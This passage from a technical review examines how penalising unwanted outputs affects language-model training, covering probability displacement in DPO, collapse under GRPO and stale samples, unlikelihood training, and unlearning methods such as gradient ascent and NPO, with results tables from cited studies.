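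Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study a model that ignores word order, giving each word the same score at every position. They prove that in this model, DPO moves probability from the preferred answer towards strings that repeat a single word. That word is the one whose count in the preferred answer exceeds its count in the rejected answer by the most.

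For example, suppose the vocabulary has five words and "the film was great" is preferred to "the film was dull". Both answers have four words, so the normalisers cancel, and each training step raises the score of "great" and lowers the score of "dull" by the same amount.

| Score of "great" | "the film was great" | "the film was dull" | "great great great great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
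| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.00027 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.00060 | 0.000011 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.000070 | 0.0000002 | 0.57 |

The loss improves in every row. By the last row, the preferred answer has lost more than 95% of its probability, and the model produces a meaningless repetition more than half the time. Anyone who sampled from the model would find the repetition at once. Unlike the original pair, a pair that rejected the repetition in favour of "the film was great" would correct this by lowering the score of "great" by three units for every unit it added to each of "the", "film" and "was".

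The repetition becomes more likely because it shares the score of "great" with the preferred answer. Explanation four therefore relies on shared parameters to explain why the drift starts, and adds a reason why nothing stops it.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes DPO by treating each answer's log-ratio as separately adjustable. A DPO step raises an answer's log-ratio if the answer beats its rivals in the data more often than the model implies it should, and lowers it if the answer wins less often than implied. When the two rates agree, the log-ratio does not change, much as in noise-contrastive estimation. An answer that never appears in the data gets no update, because the loss does not depend on its log-ratio. Kim, Bai and colleagues recommend adding high-quality answers to the data and updating the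 data as the model changes.

Kim and colleagues' experiments show where treating log-ratios as separate stops being a good approximation. After one step on a single pair, the preferred answer rose, the rejected one fell and unrelated answers hardly moved, as the theory predicts. But an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also rose. After a step on a whole batch, many preferred answers fell, which they attribute to similarities between answers.

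*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. PPO generates answers from the current model, scores them with a separately trained reward model, and penalises drift from the reference model on those same answers. Xu and colleagues prove that every solution PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has other solutions that PPO can't find. In their example, the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three answers, and raters prefer the first to the second. The DPO loss is at its lowest whenever the second answer has probability zero, so one solution is a model that gives 0.1 to the first answer and 0.9 to the unseen third. PPO excludes this solution because its penalty is infinite if the model gives the third answer any probability.

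A softmax never gives an answer exactly zero probability, so the counter-example is a limiting case. For this reason, Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also scored such answers too highly, but the penalty kept their probability low.

They saw a far worse failure in a 34-billion-parameter code model. After one pass of DPO on a dataset's stored correct and incorrect programs, the model solved none of the test problems and wrote many meaningless snippets. It had solved 15.2% before DPO, and with PPO it solved 22.4%. The failure is consistent with mismatched negatives, but they cannot fully explain it, because an iterative version of DPO that is meant to reduce the mismatch still solved only 3.2%.

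*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage with a constant $C$, the largest factor by which any model under consideration could exceed the reference model's probability for any answer. If the implied reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on answers from the reference model, DPO falls short of the best possible model by an amount of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $C$ is infinite, DPO can fit the covered answers almost perfectly and still perform arbitrarily badly. The paper assumes a more accurate fit than preference data can guarantee, so this failure does not depend on a badly learned reward. Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward needs $C$ to be finite only across models within a limited divergence from the reference.

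For language models, $C$ is finite but enormous. A typical preferred answer in Ren and Sutherland's experiments had a probability of about $10^{-56}$. If the models under consideration include one that always gives that answer, $C$ is at least $10^{56}$, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. DPO could still work, because the bound describes the worst case. Song and colleagues point out that the smaller constant for reinforcement learning can also be exponentially large.

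### Negatives without a verdict

The analogy with energy-based training is weak in one respect. Raters have judged each rejected answer to be worse than another answer, whereas the negative samples in maximum likelihood training are unrated and may be as good as anything in the data.

Wang, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*, train a language model with negatives that nobody has judged good or bad. Like Grathwohl and colleagues with image classifiers, they use the logits' overall level to help define an energy, here for the text so far. The negatives are texts the model has generated, weighted to correct for the difference between the ordinary model and its energy-based version. When the samples include text unlike the data, the update makes that text less likely. Some samples will be good sentences, but making them less likely does no lasting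 harm, because similar sentences occur in the data and the positive phase makes them more likely again. Wang and colleagues report better results than comparable methods in language modelling and translation.

DPO can keep pushing a rejected answer's probability towards zero unless that answer sometimes wins. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and −5, the reference model finds them equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1. The ideal model gives them probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and less than 0.001. If many raters compare the first two, the second wins 27% of the time, and DPO stops once the first is 2.7 times as likely. If there is only one rating and the first answer wins, DPO keeps pushing the second towards zero because it never sees the second win. The third answer is by far the worst, but DPO doesn't push it down because it never appears in a pair.

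Negative samples show what the model produces too often, while rejected answers show what raters like less than something else. Chen and colleagues combine the two by using the model's scores to sample from lower-ranked answers. In one dataset, they also removed each prompt's second-ranked answer because it might not be worse than the first, a concern that would not arise in pure likelihood training.

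Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the two signals separate. It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs. It also samples unlabeled answers from the current model and pushes each one's log-probability in the opposite direction to its log-ratio, which lowers the probability of answers that have become more likely than they were under the reference model. In the film review example, this would push down the repetition as soon as the model began to produce it.

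When summarizing Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO diverged less from the reference model than one trained with DPO (49 versus 69) and had a higher win rate (50.5% versus 44.4%). On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 8B model won 30.7% of length-corrected comparisons with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. Nobody judged the new samples, so these gains support the view that training needs something to hold down the probability of unseen answers, even when nobody knows which of them are bad.

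But an unseen answer can also be the best one. Song and colleagues describe three answers whose scores depend on shared features, with the second answer's score always midway between the other two. All three start with a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer the second answer over the first lowers the first score and raises the third by the same amount. When the scores reach −2, 0 and 2, the probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The preferred answer has lost most of its probability to the third, which nobody rated and which is the optimal answer in their example. HyPO's penalty would discourage the third answer just as it would a meaningless repetition, because the penalty doesn't measure quality.

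## Do negatives drawn from the current model prevent collapse?

If the failures come from penalising answers that the model would rarely write, penalising answers it has just written should prevent them. If they come from the form of the loss, or from representations that good and bad answers share, using newly sampled answers should help much less.

There are two reasons to expect samples from the current model to help. The first is that the penalty fades as the wrong answer becomes less likely. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 and training lowers its log-probability at every step. The downward push on its score starts at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and grows to 0.99 by the time its probability has dropped to 0.01. If training instead penalises the answer only when the model produces it, the push of 0.99 applies to only 1% of samples, so the average push is about 0.01.

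Second, squeezing cancels on average. A penalty raises the scores of the other outputs in proportion to their probability, but when the penalised outputs are samples from the model, the penalties also directly lower each output's score in the same proportion. If training penalised every sample equally, the average update would be zero, so the model changes only because training treats right and wrong samples differently.

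### Online and offline preference training

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of sampling fresh answers from the current model and of lowering the probability of bad answers separately. They used a toy problem with ten-token answers, language tasks that reward a certain length, and ordinary preference data. Fresh samples helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. They made little difference when the reward favoured answers of typical length, which the model already wrote. Lowering the probability of bad answers helped even with stored data. On the length tasks where the best answers started out unlikely, DPO on freshly sampled pairs did best.

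Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the probability of preferred answers under ordinary DPO. It fell in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, even though that model had written both answers in each pair before training. It rose in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models. We would expect the opposite if answers from elsewhere were the main problem. They suggest that the UltraFeedback answers differed more in meaning and that the larger model had more capacity to separate them.

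Later comparisons mostly favour data sampled from the current model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared methods at the same divergence from the starting model and found that online training generally did better. Offline training improved when its data resembled the starting model's outputs.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of staleness by varying only the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. In all their DPO runs, the model being trained wrote its own answers. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained separate models for chat and mathematics. Each chat pair contained the answers a reward model rated best and worst, while each mathematics pair contained a correct answer and an incorrect one.

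| Training | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | – | – | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

Refreshing the samples made a large difference on chat and a smaller one on mathematics. But samples up to ten updates old worked almost as well as new ones, and in mathematics samples up to 100 updates old did too. The scores are weak evidence about collapse. For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts, so a run that deteriorated later would still score well.

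Fresh answers, sampled from the current model, are not always better training data than stored ones. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained Llama 3, Zephyr and Phi-2 in two rounds, with every combination of fresh and stored answers, and found that the better source depended on the model and on how far its preference training had progressed. One likely reason is that a model trained on its own answers can't learn from good answers it never produces. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a general limit of online preference training.

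### Learning from the model's own mistakes

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the negatives are the model's own failed attempts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the last method in the table, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, weights every token of that answer.

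If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are correct, the weights are +0.58 and −1.73. The eight weights always add up to zero, and the rarer outcome gets the weight with the larger absolute value. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split this signal in two by training one copy of a model only on its correct answers, making them more likely, and another only on its wrong answers, making them less likely. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts scores 2% on it at pass@1 but over 99% at pass@256, so pass@k at high $k$ shows whether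 training has removed solutions the model could once find.

The table gives results in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 7,500 competition problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
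| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model that trained only on its mistakes did nearly as well as GRPO at pass@1 and kept all of its original pass@256 on MATH. Its outputs stayed about as varied as before training, whereas training only on correct answers quickly made outputs less varied. The AIME differences at pass@256 are small, since each problem is worth 3.3 points.

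Samples from the model are usually outputs it gives high probability, so penalizing a wrong answer often lowers the probability of the most likely output. This spreads probability over other outputs instead of concentrating it. The penalty's gradient is also small where the model is nearly certain. If a wrong answer contains a token with a probability of 0.99, such as part of a common phrase, the gradient on that token's logit is only 0.01 in size.

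To see how the two kinds of training differ, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of two right answers, A and B, and 0.6 to a wrong answer, C.

| Event | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a sample of A | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Penalise a sample of C | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Average over samples, rewards only | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Average over samples, penalties only | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.24 |

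The averages are identical because the chances of a right answer and a wrong answer add up to one, so raising the first is the same goal as lowering the second. The differences that Zhu and colleagues measured must therefore come from how training estimates these averages, with eight samples per problem and several updates per batch. Rewarding one right answer, A, lowers the probability of another, B. B is then less likely to appear in the next batch, so random sampling can shift the model towards a single right answer. Penalising a wrong answer, C, leaves A and B equally likely.

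However, Zhu and colleagues report in an appendix that performance declined noticeably when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of updates, but not when they also rewarded correct answers at a tenth of the usual weight. Fresh negatives alone were therefore not enough to keep training stable. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Qwen models, which already reason well before this training.

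Removing the negatives can do more damage. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with tools. The model averaged 36.2% on three tests and made 3.3 tool calls per attempt when trained with both rewards and penalties, but it averaged 9.8% and stopped using tools when the penalties were removed.

### Correct answers that fail to gain

None of these scores shows what happens to the probability of a correct answer when training penalises the wrong ones beside it. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured it directly:

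1. They sampled eight answers to a question and kept the question only if some were correct and some wrong.
2. They made a single GRPO update on those eight answers.
3. They recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct ones.
4. They restored the original weights and moved on to the next question.

This is close to an ideal test of the sampling explanation, because the negatives come from the model being updated. Many correct answers barely became more likely, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a significant share became less likely. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they repeated the update without the penalties, the likelihood of the correct answers rose much more, in many cases several times as much.

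The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong answer correctly picked out the primes from its list of odd numbers, but the list stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and gave eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer equally, including the correct steps. Other wrong answers contained the right number in the wrong format.

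Deng and colleagues extended the CHES score to groups of answers to predict which questions would have the smallest gains. For the DeepSeek model, the ten questions ranked highest by the new score included five of the ten with the smallest gains. For a Qwen model, they included six. A random ranking would include about two. So the similarity of the answers' representations helps predict displacement even when the samples are drawn from the current model.

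The penalties were still useful overall. Without them, the Qwen model averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. The proposed fix, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), therefore keeps the penalties but weakens them on the tokens most likely to make correct answers less probable. NTHR raised the Qwen model's average to 41.9% and a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 33.9% to 36.3%. These improvements are small, but in the single-update test NTHR also made the probability of correct answers increase more across all the questions.

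Avoiding near misses would remove useful negatives. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work by Hamdan and Yuret, who found that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The most informative negatives may therefore also interfere most with correct answers.

### Collapse in search agents

In ordinary mathematics training, this displacement slows learning but doesn't stop it. It appears to do much more harm in models that learn to use a search engine, which write a query, read the results, perhaps search again, and then answer. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen models this way, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. Under plain GRPO, the reward of all four fell to zero within 300 updates.

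They describe three phases, with the timing of one run:

- **Stagnation.** The reward rises, but the probability of correct answers hardly changes.
- **Steady decay, from about update 60 to 120.** Correct answers slowly become less likely, while the reward keeps rising and the gradients stay a normal size.
- **Acceleration, after about update 120.** The probability of correct answers drops sharply, the gradients grow very large and the reward collapses.

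A developer who watched only the reward during the second phase would see nothing wrong. Single-update tests at different points in training showed the same progression. Between updates 120 and 140, correct answers became less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

Tool use makes displacement worse in two ways. First, an attempt usually begins with a search query, and a good query can still lead to a wrong answer. By update 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct attempt, and GRPO penalised those searches along with the mistakes that followed. Second, search results are text the model did not write and would not have predicted, and each further round of results lowers the probability of what the model writes next. Unlikely tokens get larger updates, so the penalties on wrong attempts become stronger.

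Deng and colleagues argue that these effects reinforce each other, because falling probabilities lead to larger pushes, which lower the probabilities further. Towards the end, the models produced random tokens and their distributions became much flatter. Squeezing would have concentrated probability on a few tokens, so it does not describe this collapse well.

The repair penalizes the model when a search or an answer from an attempt with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely, counting only the tokens whose probability fell. At a penalty weight of 0.01, it delayed one model's collapse from about update 200 to 220. At 0.2, training stayed stable. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests rose from 33.6% to 44.1% for the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, and from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model. The lower figures are earlier researchers' reported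 results for the best checkpoints before collapse.

The full training runs test this less cleanly than the single updates do. The repair compares the current model with the one that produced the samples, so it has no effect until the two differ. That suggests training made more than one update per batch, and that some samples came from a slightly older version of the model. Other researchers have blamed similar collapses on a mismatch between the program that generates text and the one that computes gradients, which round numbers differently and so give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

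*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports this mismatch in a model with a trillion parameters. When the model was trained without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities kept widening, the outputs lost their variety and the reward crashed. With the penalty, training was stable.

Fresh samples can also be too similar to provide a useful training signal. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), models given too much ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly identical answers in each group of eight, so the GRPO weights shrank towards zero, and the gradients shrank with them. One such model's pass@1 fell from 8.5% at update 50 to 2.0% at update 200.

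### When samples grow stale

Developers often reuse samples because generating them is slow. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why this is dangerous for wrong answers in particular. REINFORCE is the simplest form of this training, which moves the log-probability of each sample in proportion to its reward. Suppose an older model $\mu$ produced the samples, and rewards are +1 and −1. Training then maximises

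$$\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \mu(y)\log\pi(y).$$

With a fixed set of negatives, the summed log-probability of the desired outputs cannot exceed zero, but the term that rewards making the negatives less likely can grow without limit, as in gradient ascent. Drawing fresh negatives from the current model avoids this because an output that has become unlikely is rarely sampled again, so training rarely pushes its probability down further.

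The repair imitates fresh sampling by multiplying the push on each wrong answer by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\, 1\right).$$

If a wrong answer has dropped to 1% of its original probability, it gets 1% of the full weight, which matches how often it would appear among fresh samples relative to the old ones. Capping the weight at 1 keeps any one answer from dominating. Right answers always get full weight, so training can still raise the probability of one that has become unlikely. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper bound if the weight on wrong answers can shrink to zero, but not if it stops at any positive minimum. Noise-contrastive estimation works with fixed negatives for a similar reason.

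Experiments on the tapered method used Llama 3 8B and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with 16 answers per problem written by the starting model. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs contained no answer in the required form. PPO, which stops adjusting a probability once it has moved too far, made little progress. DPO did fairly well, but the tapered method did better. Training on right answers alone was stable but reached a substantially lower accuracy. The best results came when right answers made up 10% to 20% of the total weight.

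*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tested much staler samples, using one batch for 1,024 updates. GRPO normally ignores a token if its probability has moved more than 20% in the direction training pushes it. With that limit, training was stable but levelled off early. With a much looser limit, the model learned quickly and then collapsed, after the tokens in wrong answers had become far less likely than when they were sampled.

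They then removed different parts of the wrong answers from training to find out which updates did the damage. Leaving out the tokens that came after extremely unlikely ones helped, but leaving out the unlikely tokens themselves did not. Suppose one token's probability has fallen to a ten-thousandth of its old value, while the next token's is still at 90%. GRPO gives the next token a weight of 0.9. But the current model would reach that point in the text only a ten-thousandth as often as the old one, so the damage in this case does come from using the old model's samples, and fresh sampling would almost never produce this update.

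When Tian and colleagues dropped every wrong answer that contained such a token, training became stable. They refreshed the samples only four times over 4,096 updates, while standard GRPO would refresh them 1,024 times, and they matched or exceeded its average accuracy on four of five models.

Training on stale right answers can also do harm. DeepSeek-V3.2's training drops stale answers only if they are wrong. *CARM* (2026) tested this rule on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 60.3% on three years of AIME problems. The model scored 75.6% when the rule also dropped stale right answers. This result fits poorly with the tapered method, which gives old right answers full weight, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

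Fresh sampling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for stable training. It removes the runaway push against answers the model has already stopped writing, but a weight that shrinks with an answer's probability can do much the same for old samples. Fresh sampling also doesn't remove the interference between similar answers. In the single-update tests, the samples came directly from the model being updated, and correct answers still lost probability when they shared most of their steps with wrong ones.

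## Can a penalty work without positive examples?

A fading penalty kept the tapered method stable, but that method also rewarded correct answers. Unlikelihood training and unlearning are a better test of whether limiting the penalty is enough to keep training stable, because their penalties mark text the model should stop producing without indicating what it should produce instead.

### How hard each loss pushes

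Let $p$ be the probability of an unwanted token and $s$ its logit. Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, which rises with the logit at the rate $1-p$, so it pushes the logit down by $1-p$. The unlikelihood loss is $-\log(1-p)$. Since $p$ rises with the logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, the push is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

For NPO, differentiating $-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ with respect to the log-ratio $\rho$ gives $2\sigma(\beta\rho)$. The log-ratio also rises with the logit at the rate $1-p$, so the push is

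$$2\sigma(\beta\rho)\,(1-p),$$

which is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 1 at a log-ratio of 0, 0.54 at −10 and 0.013 at −50. The table compares the three pushes on a single token that starts with a probability of 0.9.

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
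| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.67 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest when the token's probability is near zero, while unlikelihood pushes hardest when it is highest. For a single token, NPO stays close to gradient ascent for a long time. When the log-ratio reaches −10, the token's probability is about 0.00004, but NPO still pushes at more than half its full strength. NPO's weight falls sooner on longer texts because the log-ratio adds up the changes in all their tokens. If every token loses 10% of its probability, the weight drops to 0.95 for a text of 10 tokens and to 0.52 for a text of 100.

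These differences add up over many steps. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.1, and each step lowers its log-probability by the size of the push on its logit. The table shows the total fall in log-probability.

| Steps | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.4 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6.9 | 76 |

Unlikelihood and NPO lower an output's probability more slowly as it becomes less likely, but they never stop, because each loss approaches its lower bound of zero only as the probability approaches zero. Bounding a loss therefore limits how much it can still improve, but not how much the model can change.

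### Penalising repetition

Welleck and colleagues tested unlikelihood on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Besides the token-level loss, they tried a sequence-level version. In this version, the model is given 50 words and generates the next 100, and the loss penalises the words in any phrase the model repeats, so the negatives come from the current model.

The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were repeats when the model always chose the most likely next word. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower is better. The last column shows how often crowdworkers preferred a model's continuations to the baseline's. For that comparison, both models used beam search, which compares several candidate continuations while generating text.

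| Training | Repeated sequences | Perplexity | Preferred to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.6 | – |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.9 | 57% |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.4 | 71% |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 | 82% |
| Human text | 0.6% | – | – |

The sequence-level training took only 1,500 updates, and perplexity barely changed. But Welleck and colleagues never used the penalty alone. Their token-level training included the ordinary likelihood loss at every word, and about half of the sequence-level updates were ordinary training on human text. Their results show that a fading penalty works well alongside positive examples, but not whether it could work without them.

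Token-level unlikelihood can have side effects even with positive examples. Lin, Han and Joty (2021) reported in *Straight to the Gradient* that it raised perplexity from 13.2 to 16.1 on the same Wikipedia dataset. Their alternative, ScaleGrad, has no separate penalty. It shrinks the probabilities of words that have not yet appeared, rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, and uses the result in the ordinary likelihood gradient. Perplexity rose only to 14.2, and the model repeated itself less than with unlikelihood.

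In the three-token example, suppose A has already appeared in the text, but C and the correct token, B, have not. With the setting Lin and colleagues used, ScaleGrad pushes A, B and C by −0.91, +0.93 and −0.02. It strengthens the negative phase for A and still pushes C down, whereas unlikelihood pushes C up by 0.09.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* points out that unlikelihood can even raise the probability of a token it is meant to penalise. One of Welleck and colleagues' baseline continuations listed languages and ended by repeating "Portuguese". Suppose "Spanish" and "Portuguese" have both occurred, neither is the correct next word, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. With equal weights on the two losses, the likelihood term and the penalty on "Portuguese" each push the logit of "Portuguese" down by 0.1. The penalty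 on "Spanish" pushes that logit up by 0.1 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.4, so the net push is upward by 0.2.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* also found sequence-level unlikelihood sensitive to the size of the training steps. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with it required a tenth of the learning rate used for other methods, because otherwise the model produced massive ungrammatical repetitions. So a penalty on repetition can cause repetition if the steps are too large.

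Their own loss compares the correct token with the 60 tokens before it and leaves all other logits unchanged, much as DPO does for a pair of single tokens. It reduced repeated four-token sequences to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for unlikelihood and 1.1% in human text. But perplexity on short texts rose from 26 to 64.

### Penalising unwanted replies

Gradient ascent can also work if developers decide when to stop and keep training on ordinary data. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used it to stop chatbots from giving malicious replies. They listed 500 unwanted sentences, such as "no one will help you", and trained the model on them in four steps:

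1. Search for an input that makes the model give a listed sentence a high probability.
2. Take one gradient-ascent step on that sentence.
3. Take one ordinary training step on real dialogue.
4. Repeat the two training steps until the sentence's probability is below a threshold, then move on to the next sentence.

The threshold was the model's average word probability on normal replies, so training stopped lowering a listed sentence's probability once it was no more likely than ordinary text. The table shows how often the search succeeded before and after this training, for the listed sentences and for similar ones that He and Glass kept out of training.

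| Dataset | Listed sentences | Held-back sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | 16.4% to 0% | 12.6% to 2.0% | 59.5 to 60.4 |
| Switchboard phone calls | 27.8% to 3.8% | 27.6% to 13.4% | 42.8 to 42.9 |
| OpenSubtitles film dialogue | 40.7% to 5.8% | 36.6% to 12.2% | 70.8 to 77.9 |

He and Glass report that they needed ordinary training steps to preserve the model's original performance. Even with these steps, the penalty sometimes made words that the unwanted sentences share with normal speech, such as "you" and "are", unlikely in ordinary text. This happened especially when the ordinary steps had a small weight. They solved the problem by exempting six common words and the end-of-sentence marker from the penalty.

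A second experiment penalised replies that the model used too often, such as "I don't know". On Switchboard, the most common reply fell from 37% of replies to 10%, the same share as in the real conversations. But every penalised reply ended with the end-of-sentence marker, so the model learned to avoid the marker and wrote long, ungrammatical replies. Removing the penalty on the marker made replies extremely short, but reducing it to a tenth of its usual size worked.

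### Catastrophic collapse

Unlearning usually involves far more text than a list of 500 sentences, and gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Each step changes the model about as much as the one before. Zhang and colleagues identify this constant rate of change as a main cause of catastrophic collapse. Later steps remove nothing more, but they still change parameters that the model uses for other text.

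The biographies in their experiments come from the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The chat model first learned about all 200 and then had to forget some of them. They measured forget quality with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw those authors, and counted a result above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A separate utility score covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general knowledge.

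When the model had to forget two authors, or 1% of the data, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. With 5% or 10% to forget, its forget quality never reached 0.05. Forget quality can fall as unlearning continues because a model that never saw an author answers questions about that author with fluent guesses, and gibberish is as easy to distinguish from those guesses as a correct answer is. As in Hopfield networks, the result depends on the amount of unlearning, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that developers could use to decide when to stop.

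Simpler scores can miss the collapse. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then asked it about the professions of an invented author's parents. The model output the word "always" hundreds of times. This reply scored zero, the best possible result, on three standard measures of remaining knowledge, including word overlap with the original answer.

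### Slower divergence under NPO

Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent in logistic regression, a classifier with one layer and two possible labels. The proof assumes that the model has at least as many parameters as examples to forget. After $t$ steps, the change in the model's logits on those examples is proportional to $t$ for gradient ascent but grows only like $\log t$ for NPO.

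The proof assumes that the examples' inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so a push on one example hardly affects the rest. But in a language model, much of the damage comes from pushes that spread to other text. The theorem also covers only the examples to be forgotten, and the model it describes keeps moving away from its starting point.

The TOFU experiments supported NPO more strongly when training also included a retain loss, the ordinary likelihood loss on the data the model should remember. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At 10%, NPO with the retain loss was the only method that combined meaningful forgetting with good utility.

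With 50% of the data to forget, NPO with equally weighted losses reached a forget quality of only about 0.001, though every other method did worse. Raising the weight on the retain loss to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05 and kept utility above 0.55. With 90% to forget, a weight of 12 met the same two thresholds.

So the more the model had to forget, the more weight its positive examples needed. Retain data also improved forgetting. At 10%, forget quality rose as the weight on the retain loss increased from 0 to 2, then fell at 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent answers with wrong details, as it would if it had never seen the authors.

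### What retain data add

NPO also collapses without retain data. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget everything about a famous person. They built questions and answers from the Wikipedia pages of 20 such people. Their retain data consisted of general instructions and questions about closely connected people. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five of the 20 people. Choi and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, so their forget quality score combines several direct measures of how much of this information remains in the model. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

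| Method | Forget quality | Retain quality | Average of eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.9 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| NPO | 89.7 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| DPO, preferring "I don't know" | 76.3 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
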